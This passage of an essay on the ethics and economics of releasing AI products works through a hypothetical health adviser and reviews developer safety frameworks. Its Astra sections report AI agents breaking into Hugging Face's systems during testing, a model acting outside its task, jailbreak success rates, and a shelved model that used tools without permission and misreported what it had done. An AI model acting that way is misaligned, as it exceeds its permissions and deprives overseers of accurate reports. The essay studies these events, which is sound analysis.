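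These were small groups of people who happened to be in a park, but the result has held up. *Quantifying the Knobe effect* (Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder, 2026) presented the chairman's story to a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany. The harm was called intentional by 90.5%, and the help by only 7.5%. In an exploratory comparison, this gap was about 11 percentage points larger among managers than among other respondents, which gives no support to the idea that managers are more forgiving.

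Most people do not seem to call the harm intentional just because they want to blame the chairman and have no other way to do it. Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler tested this in *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?* by asking 67 people to rank four statements about him, two of which blamed him for knowingly causing harm. About 52% ranked first the statement that he acted intentionally and was to blame, while 21% ranked first the statement that he was to blame but did not act intentionally.

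Scanlon notes that "intention" has a broad and a narrow sense. In the broad sense, people do something intentionally if they know they are doing it. In the narrow sense, their intention is their reason for acting. A company that releases a product knowing that it will kill 300 people causes the deaths intentionally in the broad sense, even though they are not its reason for releasing the product.

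Persuading people that it didn't cause the harm intentionally wouldn't help the company much. In the German study, 110 people said that the chairman had not harmed the environment intentionally. They still gave him an average blame rating of 3.7 on a scale from 1 (no blame) to 6, compared with 5.3 from those who thought he had. However, the chairman was openly indifferent to the harm, so a company that worked hard to prevent one might be blamed less.

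The experiments also raise a problem for the doctrine of double effect. If people call a harm intentional because they disapprove of it, its being intentional isn't independent evidence that it was wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a man who diverts a trolley onto a railway worker to save a rare flower. Many people would say that he intended the worker's death, but wouldn't say the same of someone who diverted the trolley to save five people. Yet the worker's death is no more useful for saving the flower than for saving the five people.

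A team that has already decided to launch a product may make the opposite mistake and call every harm a side effect. It would be better for somebody with no stake in the launch to apply Donagan's test before the team sees the totals.

### Why a consequentialist might forbid harmful means

If only outcomes matter, harming some people as a means to helping more is not wrong in principle. McMahan reports that most consequentialists have always accepted this. Many still support firm rules against it, because people who allow themselves to use harmful means often misjudge whether the benefits outweigh the harms.

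Suppose that when companies conclude that a harmful means is worthwhile, they are right one time in ten. Each correct decision saves a net 600 lives, and each mistaken one loses a net 200. The average result is 0.1 × 600 − 0.9 × 200, a loss of 120 lives per decision, so a complete ban on harmful means would save more lives than letting companies judge each case. Case-by-case judgment would do better than the ban only if companies were right more than a quarter of the time.

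Harmful means also give a company the wrong incentives, because reducing the harm can reduce the benefit too. Both plans start with a net gain of 600 lives a year. If the ordinary adviser's company cuts its fatal errors from 300 to 100, it still prevents 900 deaths, and its net gain rises to 800. If the other company withholds fewer warnings, so that only 100 people die, it loses two-thirds of its data. If its benefit falls in proportion, it prevents only 300 deaths, and its net gain drops to 200.

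If the scheme became public, users might also stop believing any health adviser, because they can't tell which warnings a company is withholding. If the scandal drove away a third of an honest adviser's users, that adviser would save 200 fewer lives a year.

An act consequentialist judges each act by its own outcomes, so she treats a rule against harmful means as a tool and would break it if she were certain that doing so would turn out better. A rule consequentialist thinks an act is right if it follows the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results. He can therefore say that withholding the warnings is wrong even on the rare occasion when it would save more lives.

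The usual reply is that this gives the wrong reason. If someone asks why the company shouldn't let 300 people die for data, "because companies that do this tend to miscalculate" seems to miss the point, since the company would wrong those people even if its calculation were perfect. Rule consequentialists must also explain why anyone should follow a rule when breaking it would clearly be better, given that good outcomes were the reason for having the rule.

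The reply is persuasive to anyone who trusts the intuition behind it, but some consequentialists don't. They think our horror at using people may be a habit that evolved or spread because it usually prevents harm, and that it gives no insight into cases where it doesn't. Neither side can refute the other by describing more cases, because they disagree about whether reactions to cases are evidence.

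A company can usually act on the rule without settling this dispute. It should reject any plan that would stop working if the people it harms were safe, unless they have agreed to take part. The dispute would affect the decision only if the company were certain that a harmful means would save far more people than it killed. An act consequentialist would then have to go ahead, but she should first ask how the company became so certain, since it expected to profit from the data.

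## Choosing between release, delay and release in stages

A company can avoid harmful means and still release a product too early, or to too many people at once. The health adviser's company has a working version now, and knows that a year of work would cut the deaths it causes from 300 a year to 100. The engineers can do that work whether or not anyone is using the adviser. Over five years, the net deaths avoided are:

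| Option | First year | Next four years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone now, never repair | 600 | 4 × 600 | 3,000 |
| Delay a year, then release a repaired version | 0 | 4 × 800 | 3,200 |
| Release to one user in ten, then a repaired version to everyone | 60 | 4 × 800 | 3,260 |
| Release to everyone now, repair after a year | 600 | 4 × 800 | 3,800 |

Releasing now and repairing later saves 600 more lives than delaying, because users get the repaired version on the same day either way. Delay looks good compared with a release that nobody ever repairs. Anyone who recommends delay therefore needs a reason to think that releasing would prevent the repair or that the company couldn't undo the release.

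Release can prevent repair, because managers may move the engineers to new features once the adviser is on sale. If *p* is the probability that the company does the repair after a full release, then full release is worth 3,000 + 800 × *p*, which is more than the 3,200 from delay only if *p* is above 25%. A company that has rarely fixed its released products should delay.

Some releases are impossible to undo. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed a model that anyone would be able to download. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* quotes OpenAI's chief executive as saying that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". Weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves. OpenAI released its open-weight models that August. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off, although users may depend on it by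 then, as some did on GPT-4o.

### A harm that appears only in use

Suppose there is also a 10% chance that the adviser has an unlisted harm that would kill 10,000 people a year at full scale. Nobody can detect it until people have used the adviser for a year. If the company releases the adviser to everyone now and can't withdraw it, the expected result over five years is 3,800 − 0.1 × 50,000 = −1,200 lives.

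With a staged release, the company learns whether the adviser causes the harm while only a million people are exposed. If it doesn't, which has a 90% chance, the release gains 3,260 lives. If it does, the adviser saves 60 people and kills 1,000 before the company withdraws it, a net loss of 940 lives. The expected gain is 0.9 × 3,260 − 0.1 × 940 = 2,840 lives.

| Option | If the company can't withdraw | If it withdraws after a year of use |
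|---|---|---|
| Delay a year, then release to everyone | −800 | 1,960 |
| Release to one user in ten, then to everyone | −840 | 2,840 |
| Release to everyone now, repair after a year | −1,200 | 2,480 |

Never releasing the adviser is worth 0, so the company shouldn't release it if withdrawal is impossible. Delay is the worst of the three options when withdrawal is possible. Waiting a year doesn't reduce the risk of a harm that appears only in use, so the company would then expose all 10 million people to the same 10% chance of that harm.

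Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. For the staged release, it is 3,680 lives, the difference between 2,840 and −840. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described this value in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), using the example of whether to develop a natural area. People can develop the land later if they preserve it now, but they can't restore it after developing it. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year. He showed that someone who replaces uncertain future benefits with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often, even if she isn't averse to risk.

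Using averages can also make a company too cautious. An average year of the repaired adviser at full scale is worth 800 − 1,000 = −200 lives, so a company that looked only at the average would never release it. The staged release has an expected loss of 40 lives in its first year (60 saved minus 0.1 × 1,000 killed), but it also has a 90% chance of going on to save 3,200 people, which is worth an expected 2,880 lives.

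That gain depends on the first stage revealing the harm. If *s* is the probability that it does, and the company otherwise expands and never withdraws, the staged release is worth 3,680 × *s* − 840, which is negative when *s* is below about 23%. A small release may reveal little about crowded surgeries, for example, because a tenth of the users may be too few to crowd them.

The first stage also concentrates the danger on the first users. If the harm exists, each of them has a one-in-1,000 chance of dying from it that year, and they take that risk mostly for the benefit of later users. The company should tell them this and let them refuse, even though volunteers may not resemble everyone else.

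The stage should last as long as the harm takes to appear. If three months were enough, the company could open the adviser to everyone after three months, repair it at the end of the year, and expect to save 3,275 lives. The company should also write down beforehand which results would make it expand, wait or withdraw, because without such a list the stage only delays the full release.

### Learning by waiting and learning by using

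Economists who model AI adoption disagree about how fast it should be, mainly because they assume different things about how people discover harms. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that people learn by waiting. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one whose output grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, but each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. If the disaster comes, some sectors that have already switched can't go back.

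A benevolent planner should let a sector switch when

yearly gain > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × loss

Here *μ* is the current probability that the technology is of the disastrous kind, *λ* is the yearly rate at which the disaster occurs if it is, and *η* is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The loss includes the lasting damage and the output of the old technology that the sector gives up. In their numerical example, *μ* starts at 20%, *λ* is 0.05 and *η* is 0.5. After 20 years without a disaster, *μ* has fallen to about 8%.

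The planner starts with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, and most of the switching comes late. With growth of 2.6% a year for the new technology and 2% for the old, the formula implies that only about 3% of sectors should have switched after 20 years. Full adoption takes about 40 years, or almost 60 if the new technology grows at 3.8%.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology should, surprisingly, spread more slowly. One reason is that they assume damage is proportional to the technology's capabilities, so a technology that improves faster also becomes dangerous faster. The other is that most of its benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay loses only a small part of them.

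These results assume that the planner learns about the disaster at the same rate whether every sector uses the technology or none does. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this as a simplification, since people can recognise many misuses before a technology is in full use, but they accept that early adoption might speed up learning or increase the risk. The assumption fits a danger that researchers can study in a laboratory, but not emotional reliance on chatbots, which OpenAI could measure only once many people were using them.

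They also focus on cases where the damage after a disaster is at least as large as the technology's whole output. They leave out ways of preventing misuse, which could justify faster adoption, so the 40 and 60 years are illustrations rather than forecasts.

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) assumes instead that regulators learn from real-world use. He finds that this generally favours faster adoption, because regulators discover harms sooner and can react to them. The argument is stronger if adoption is reversible.

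The health adviser shows why reversibility matters so much. Suppose nobody can recognise the unlisted harm until it has killed 500 people, which takes 18 days if everyone uses the adviser and six months if one user in ten does. Either way, 500 people die before the discovery, so the small release only postpones the benefits. If the company can withdraw the adviser at once, a full release is worth 3,373 lives over five years, compared with 3,130 for releasing it to one user in ten for six months and then to everyone.

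If withdrawal takes another six months, the harm kills 5,000 more people after a full release but only 500 more after a small one. The full release is then worth 2,903 lives and the staged release 3,083. A company that wants to release quickly should first find out how long withdrawal would take.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) presents a model that includes both learning by doing and learning by waiting. Some side effects become visible only after enough people have used a technology for enough time. In the model, a firm chooses how far to scale up at each date and cannot scale back down. Compared with society, the firm gains more if the technology is good or loses less if it is bad. It may also know more than the regulator.

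Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how fast she would expand the technology if she controlled it herself, forbids the firm to go faster, and updates the limit as information arrives. They prove that this gives the best worst-case result across everything the firm might know and every degree of eagerness in their model. An eager firm that chooses to go slower than the limit probably has a good reason, and society benefits from its caution.

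| Model | How people learn about harm | Can they reverse adoption? | Best speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | By waiting | Only in some sectors | Slow at first, then faster |
| Gans | By using the technology | Possibly | Generally faster, especially if reversible |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | By waiting and by using it | No | Up to a limit that changes with the evidence |

The speed limit doesn't settle whether to go fast or slowly, since the regulator still has to estimate the best path. It also doesn't help when a firm is too timid, for example because it expects lawsuits over every death it causes and gets no credit for the deaths it prevents.

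A developer can ask what would reveal each side effect it foresees. If more testing would reveal a harm, that is a reason to delay. If only use would reveal it, delay achieves little, and the size of the first release should depend on how quickly the developer could withdraw the product.

### Bostrom on how long to wait

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it, and also calculates how long to wait if safety work keeps reducing the risk. Waiting makes a launch safer, but people die of other causes in the meantime.

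A simplified version of his model shows the trade-off. Let *P* be the current risk that a launch would kill everyone, *k* the yearly rate at which safety work reduces *P*, and *m* the yearly death rate without superintelligence, which is 1/40 or 2.5%. The small value of the waiting years themselves hardly matters when a successful launch gives people 1,400 years. It is then worth waiting as long as

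*k* × *P* > *m* × (1 − *P*)

The left side is the yearly fall in the risk. The right side is the chance of dying this year and so missing a launch that would have succeeded. If the risk starts at 50%, the results are:

| Yearly rate of risk reduction (*k*) | Launch once the risk is below | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 71% | None |
| 5% | 33% | 8 years |
| 10% | 20% | 9 years |
| 100% | 2.4% | 3 years |

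Very slow or very fast progress in reducing risk favours an early launch. When progress is very slow, waiting gains almost nothing, and when it is very fast, the risk soon becomes small. Bostrom finds the same pattern in his fuller model, where the best delays are mostly under ten years, except when the initial risk is very high and progress is slow.

In a later model, he distinguishes the time before anyone can build superintelligence from a pause after someone can. He expects safety work to go fastest in the first weeks or months of the pause, because researchers can then study the real system. He therefore often recommends reaching the capability quickly and then pausing for months or a few years, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This advice depends heavily on the early burst of progress, which he assumes without measuring.

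Bostrom also replaces the fixed launch date with a policy that responds to tests. In his example, the initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, with an average of 50%. The probability of failing a test equals the risk. Ignoring any safety work in between, one pass lowers the average estimate to about 20% and one failure raises it to about 80%. The test is crude, since a system with a 20% risk would pass four times out of five. But a developer who follows the results can launch early when they are good and keep working when they are bad.

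He warns that a badly designed pause could do harm. If people pause too early and see no benefit, they may refuse to pause later when it would help. Computer hardware could keep improving during a pause, and AI could then advance in a dangerous jump when the pause ends. A temporary pause might also become permanent. These risks are good reasons to plan a pause carefully, with a purpose and conditions for ending it.

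The short delays also depend on counting only people alive now. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom counted everyone who might ever live and concluded that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of over 10 million years. Someone who gives future people even a little weight might wait much longer than his 2026 paper recommends.

### Self-driving cars

Releasing self-driving cars would save some people and kill others. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, simulated several release policies. One allowed the cars on the road once they were 10% safer than the average human driver, and the others only once they were 75% or 90% safer. In the long run, the early release saved more lives in every scenario, in some cases by more than half a million.

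Waiting did badly, as in the health adviser's first table, because people kept dying in ordinary crashes during the delay, and the self-driving cars could have improved after release. Kalra and Groves had to assume how quickly the cars would improve and spread, since almost none were in use.

An early release can also delay later progress. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car, which hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. The car was operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis the following year. If a crash like this delays safer cars by several years, the early release could lead to more deaths than it prevents.

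Waymo, a robotaxi company with the same owner as Google, has since published better data. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) found that its driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries or deaths than human drivers in the same areas, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo's own staff led the study, but the differences are too large to dismiss for that reason.

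The cars had driven too little, at 56.7 million miles, to show how many deaths they prevent. American roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so we would expect fewer than one death over that distance even with human drivers. Some problems don't appear in injury figures. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. It could correct the whole fleet with an update, which makes this kind of harm unusually easy to reverse.

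Waymo expanded slowly, one area at a time, and its cars were far more than 10% safer than human drivers by the time of the study. People sometimes use its record to support early release, but the record shows only that a staged release can go well, not whether a faster one would have saved more people.

### Fixed thresholds and case-by-case weighing

A developer could weigh benefits and harms before each release or commit in advance to a fixed threshold, such as "no full release if more than one user in 10,000 gets a false reassurance about a fatal illness". Like a ban on harmful means, a threshold will sometimes block a release that would do more good than harm, but it can save lives overall if the developer's judgment is poor.

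Suppose a company considers 100 systems. Half would each save a net 600 lives, and the other half would each cause a net 1,000 deaths. The company approves 45 of the good systems and 30 of the bad ones if it weighs each case, but 30 good and 5 bad if it uses a threshold.

| Method | Lives saved by good systems | Lives lost to bad systems | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighing each case | 27,000 | 30,000 | −3,000 |
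| Fixed threshold | 18,000 | 5,000 | +13,000 |

The threshold blocks 20 good systems but still gives a much better result than weighing each case. If the company were better at spotting bad systems and approved only 10 of them, weighing each case would give the better result, at +17,000.

Companies are likely to judge poorly just before a launch, for several reasons. Teams with the most optimistic estimates are the most likely to ask for permission to release, so the estimates for approved systems will be too optimistic on average, even if every team is honest. A company also collects revenue from every user but usually pays for only some of the harm. Acemoglu and Lensman find that firms in this position adopt a new technology too early, even when they estimate its risks correctly. And people who are days away from a launch have little time to investigate a vague worry. OpenAI released the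 April 2025 update to GPT-4o even though its testers had said that it felt slightly off.

A threshold works only if it is still in force when it becomes inconvenient. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, when there is a finite number of possible scales, their speed limit is the only policy with its worst-case guarantee that a regulator would never have reason to abandon after seeing what the firm has done. But their result concerns a regulator, and a company that sets its own limit can also remove it. The company's promise to keep the limit is more credible if an outside auditor or a regulator can stop the release.

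Thresholds can also become outdated, so a company needs a way to revise them. Revising them on a fixed schedule and publishing the reasons would be better than waiting until a finished product has failed.

### How developers' frameworks treat benefits

Leading AI companies publish safety frameworks that consist largely of thresholds for harm. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, compared several such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they set conditions for halting development and release if a developer's precautions were insufficient.

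OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that highly capable systems bring significant benefits and new risks. But when OpenAI explained in September 2026 why it could release a dangerous model, its test was whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Under this test, a model that cured cancer would need to be as safe as one that wrote advertisements. The Decoder reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that the overall risk doesn't rise. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) is more openly consequentialist. It says that Meta considers benefits as well as risks when deciding how to develop and release advanced AI.

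General safety standards differ in a similar way. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) contrasts two international standards. One defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, so that risk includes opportunities, while the other defines it by the probability and severity of harm to people. The paper mostly uses the second definition because its focus is safety.

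Leaving benefits out of a threshold makes it harder for an enthusiastic team to justify exceeding it, but the threshold can then give strange results. A limit of 100 deaths a year would block the first version of the health adviser, even though 600 more people would die than if it were released now and repaired later. The limit would also allow a horoscope app that helped nobody and killed 99 people a year.

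A company could set a higher limit on harm for medical products than for entertainment before it knows which products will need it. It could then require each product to stay within its limit and pass an ordinary comparison of benefits and harms. Otherwise, a manager who expects a product to do great good can always find its safeguards "sufficient", so the benefits may affect the decision informally.

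### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's decisions about GPT-6 Astra in 2026 combined a threshold, a delay and a staged release. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. A model reaches this threshold if, for example, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

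OpenAI was already dealing with another failure, which did not involve Astra. In July, its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face's computer systems during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful behaviour, for its latest models intended for release. It also reports that monitoring the models added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work. The pauses were about harm during development, which can happen even if a company never releases the model.

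On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level and announced that OpenAI would soon release it. OpenAI could therefore still release a model that had crossed the threshold, but it had to add safeguards and then judge whether they were good enough.

OpenAI restricted both who could use GPT-6 Astra and what it could do. A limited set of organisations got access first, and ordinary paying customers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The general version can review code and repair flaws, but Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model* reports that the model refuses to write demonstrations of how to exploit them. Only a small group of testers got the advanced abilities at first. OpenAI acknowledged that its checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate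 work, including work to defend computer systems.

Limiting the functions made sense, because the same ability helps attackers and defenders. But a few days with a limited set of organisations is a very short first stage. It might reveal faults that appear immediately, but probably not an attack that takes criminals months to prepare. OpenAI was relying mainly on its tests and its ability to stop harmful activity after release.

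The published tests are encouraging but incomplete. When people used tricks to get forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Real attempts aren't independent, but if they were, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of getting past the model's refusals at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰). OpenAI also has other layers of protection, including software that monitors conversations and extra limits on high-risk accounts. A developer needs to know how often attacks get through all the layers together, and how much damage they then do.

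OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of these tests and Astra in none. But Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026) reports that Astra sometimes acted outside its assigned task in simulated tests by the British government's AI Security Institute. OpenAI still found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect safety restrictions.

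OpenAI's documents don't estimate how much good Astra would do, how much harm it might cause or how many attacks defenders would prevent with it, so outsiders can't check whether the restricted release had a higher expected value than a longer delay. The documents do show that OpenAI made real sacrifices to slow down, which is some evidence that its threshold affected its behaviour.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI decided to rewrite its threshold framework as its models approached or reached the critical levels. Changing a rule just as it starts to matter is normally a bad sign, but the changes announced in August added monitoring and security requirements. It would be more worrying if the new version lowered the standard for releasing a Critical model.

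### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the model hadn't met the company's safety standards. According to Origo, Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within its permissions and on telling users accurately what it had done.

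OpenAI had designed the model to work more independently and to keep going when it met an obstacle. In tests, it sometimes did so by trying to use tools or services without permission. Because the same trait produced both the benefit and the side effect, engineers may find it hard to remove the harm without making the model less useful.

If a model misreports its own actions, that is an especially good reason not to rely on a staged release. A small release is useful because the developer learns what goes wrong, and inaccurate reports make this less likely. In the health adviser's case, the staged release became worse than no release when the chance of discovering the harm fell below 23%. OpenAI could still inspect records of the model's actions, but many users would have only the model's own account.

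Holding this model back also sacrificed less benefit than holding back the first Astra would have. Customers could already use GPT-6 Astra, so they lost only the improvement between the two versions. Origo also reports that OpenAI may train later models from the same base. Even a fairly small risk could therefore justify shelving this model.

The decision is also evidence against models in which risk falls steadily while developers work. Some of GPT-6.1 Astra's safety results were worse than the previous version's, even though OpenAI had done more alignment work that summer. A company that had set its release date by extrapolating the earlier improvement would have released the model in October.

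## Allowing for what other developers will do

When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, its competitors could still release their own models. Developers often argue that they shouldn't hold back because someone else will release a model if they don't. This argument is about the baseline, and it can be correct. So far, the baseline for the health adviser has assumed that nobody else offers one.

Suppose instead that if the company holds back, there is an 80% chance that a rival will give the same 10 million people a worse adviser, which would prevent 900 deaths a year and cause 500. If the company releases its adviser, the rival gets no users.

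| | Company releases | Company holds back (expected) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths prevented per year | 900 | 0.8 × 900 = 720 | 180 more |
| Deaths caused per year | 300 | 0.8 × 500 = 400 | 100 fewer |
| Net lives saved per year | 600 | 320 | 280 |

The company's counterfactual contribution, the difference its decision makes, is therefore 280 lives a year, not 600. Extra benefits account for 180 of the 280, and avoided harm accounts for the other 100.

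### Discounting benefits as well as harms

Replaceability is the degree to which others would bring about the same benefits and harms if this developer held back. It reduces both the credit for benefits and the blame for harms, so applying it only to harms is an error. A company that did so would claim all 900 deaths prevented, add the 100 deaths avoided by displacing the rival, and report a gain of 1,000 lives. An opponent who applied it only to benefits would credit the company with just 180 deaths prevented, subtract all 300 deaths caused, and report a loss of 120 lives.

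Replaceability can even make releasing a good product worse than holding it back. If the rival's adviser would cause only 100 deaths, holding back would save an expected 0.8 × 800 = 640 lives a year, which is 40 more than releasing. The result also depends on how users divide between the products. If the original, worse rival entered the market despite the company's release and took half the users, the company's contribution would fall from 280 to 200 lives a year.

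Companies also cite rivals as a reason to hurry. Over five years, releasing now and repairing the adviser after a year saves 3,800 lives. The value of waiting a year depends on whether users would later switch from the rival's product to the repaired one:

| | Lives saved if the company delays a year | Cost of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| No rival | 3,200 | 600 |
| Rival enters (80%), users switch later | 3,520 | 280 |
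| Rival enters (80%), users never switch | 2,240 | 1,560 |

If a rival's product does more good than harm, delay does less harm because people have something to use in the meantime. The company should hurry only if it expects early users to keep using whichever product they start with.

The argument is most dangerous when it justifies a product that does more harm than good. Suppose a company's product would cause a net 200 deaths a year, and a rival's would cause 300. Releasing it saves lives only if the rival is more than two-thirds likely to step in otherwise. At 80% the company can claim to save 40 lives a year, but at 60% the release adds 20 deaths a year. The company wants to launch, and if it does, nobody can check its estimate afterwards. It should at least name the rival, the product and the likely date, rather than just say that someone else would do it.

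### Harms that several developers cause together

When each company counts only the harm its own decision is likely to add, their estimates can add up to less than the harm they cause together. Suppose five companies could sell a product that will cause 200 deaths a year, whether one of them sells it or all five do. Each thinks there is a 95% chance that at least one other company will sell it, so each estimates its own contribution at 0.05 × 200 = 10 deaths a year. The five estimates add up to 50, but the companies together cause 200 deaths a year, and nobody would die if none of them sold the product.

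The philosopher Jonathan Glover discussed this kind of reasoning in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). In his example, 100 bandits raid a village where 100 people are each about to eat a bowl of 100 beans. If each bandit takes one bowl, each leaves one villager hungry. If each takes one bean from every bowl, no bandit makes a noticeable difference to anyone, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover thought we should hold each bandit responsible for his share of the total harm.

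This is a good answer when each act adds a little harm, but if one company stayed out of the market and the other four took over its customers, no one would be saved. Derek Parfit discussed such cases in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither person made him worse off than he would otherwise have been. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it does no harm by itself. The people responsible are the smallest group who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, which in the market example means all five companies.

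A consequentialist who judges each act by its own effects will object to this. If four companies are certain to sell the product, the fifth saves nobody by refusing. But she can agree that the five together have chosen badly, and she should count any influence that one company has over the rest. If a public refusal raises by ten percentage points the chance that all five hold back, it saves an expected 20 lives a year. The 95% may also hold only because each company thinks the others expect the product to be sold anyway, in which case an agreement could change it.

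### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds to the existing baseline, which makes it the right quantity for a single decision. It can depend heavily on what rivals do. Suppose criminals try every model available, and a careful company's safeguards let 10% of them through. If the only other model lets 80% through, adding the careful company's model raises the share who succeed with at least one model from 80% to 82%, assuming the safeguards fail independently. If the other model lets only 10% through, the share rises from 10% to 19%, a larger increase because the rival is safer.

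Total risk can grow a lot if every developer compares its release only with the last one. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack is 1%, and developers consider a release acceptable if it raises that chance by no more than a tenth of its current level. If each release raises it by the full tenth, the chance is 2.6% after 10 releases and 10.8% after 25. Each developer reports its marginal risk correctly, but each release becomes part of the baseline for the next.

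If a developer measures a model's risk against a fixed baseline, a rival's newer chatbot can't make that model look harmless by comparison. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework partly uses a fixed baseline. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biological weapons if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. But when OpenAI decides whether its safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, which changes as those companies release new ones.

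A fixed baseline has its own drawback, because it holds developers responsible for risks they can't prevent. If others had already raised the chance of an attack above an agreed limit, the limit would block even a defensive tool that lowered that chance. Developers should therefore publish both the risk their release adds and the total risk.

Developers should also ask whether their own release will provoke others. Suppose each release adds 0.1 percentage points of risk and has a 50% chance of prompting a rival to make a similar one. The first release adds an expected 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 + … = 0.2 percentage points of risk, twice what it adds directly.

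### OpenAI's clause on competitors

The clause lets OpenAI relax its safeguards in response to a competitor only if overall risk does not "meaningfully" increase and OpenAI rigorously confirms that the competitor has released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also say publicly that it is relaxing its safeguards, stay more protective than the competitor, and share information to support its claim that it is.

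OpenAI's reason is that a careless release raises the baseline risk and limits what its own safeguards can achieve. This is true in the example of criminals who try every model. If the rival lets 80% through, OpenAI could let 40% through instead of 10%, and the share who get through on at least one model would rise only from 82% to 88%. In return, honest users would run into fewer refusals.

Fortune (2025) reports that the clause drew criticism. One objection is that it ties OpenAI's minimum standard to the least careful competitor. Two companies with identical clauses wouldn't keep lowering each other's standards indefinitely, since each could relax its safeguards only if it stayed safer than the other, but one reckless company could lower the standard for both. The clause also doesn't require OpenAI to restore its safeguards if the rival improves. If the rival improved enough to let only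 10% of criminals through while OpenAI still let 40% through, 46% would succeed, compared with 19% if OpenAI had never relaxed its safeguards.

OpenAI doesn't define a "meaningful" increase, so it's unclear whether six percentage points would count. Choosing a number in advance would make the condition much harder to interpret loosely.

### Anthropic's conditional promises

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to promise that it would keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It dropped this promise in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in February 2026. Anthropic argued there that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought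 it likely enough to prepare for. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said in an interview quoted by PC Gamer that one-sided commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes another justification. The old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher danger threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive precautions or even a pause. This is a weakness of fixed thresholds, though an outside tester could also have dealt with it.

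The new policy still commits Anthropic to delaying its most capable models in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is under control, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has the risk under control, it will wait until it is at least as safe as they are.

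Neither promise covers a race with one careless company close behind, which is when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. If Anthropic had four close competitors, each with an independent 70% chance of being demonstrably careful, the chance that all four were demonstrably careful would be about 24%. Anthropic also says it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

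Anthropic has made the marginal-risk argument somewhat harder to use. If it goes ahead partly because of that argument while the industry's total risk is high, it must publish a comparison with its competitors, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the chief executive can't approve the decision without the board and a separate trust that helps oversee the company.

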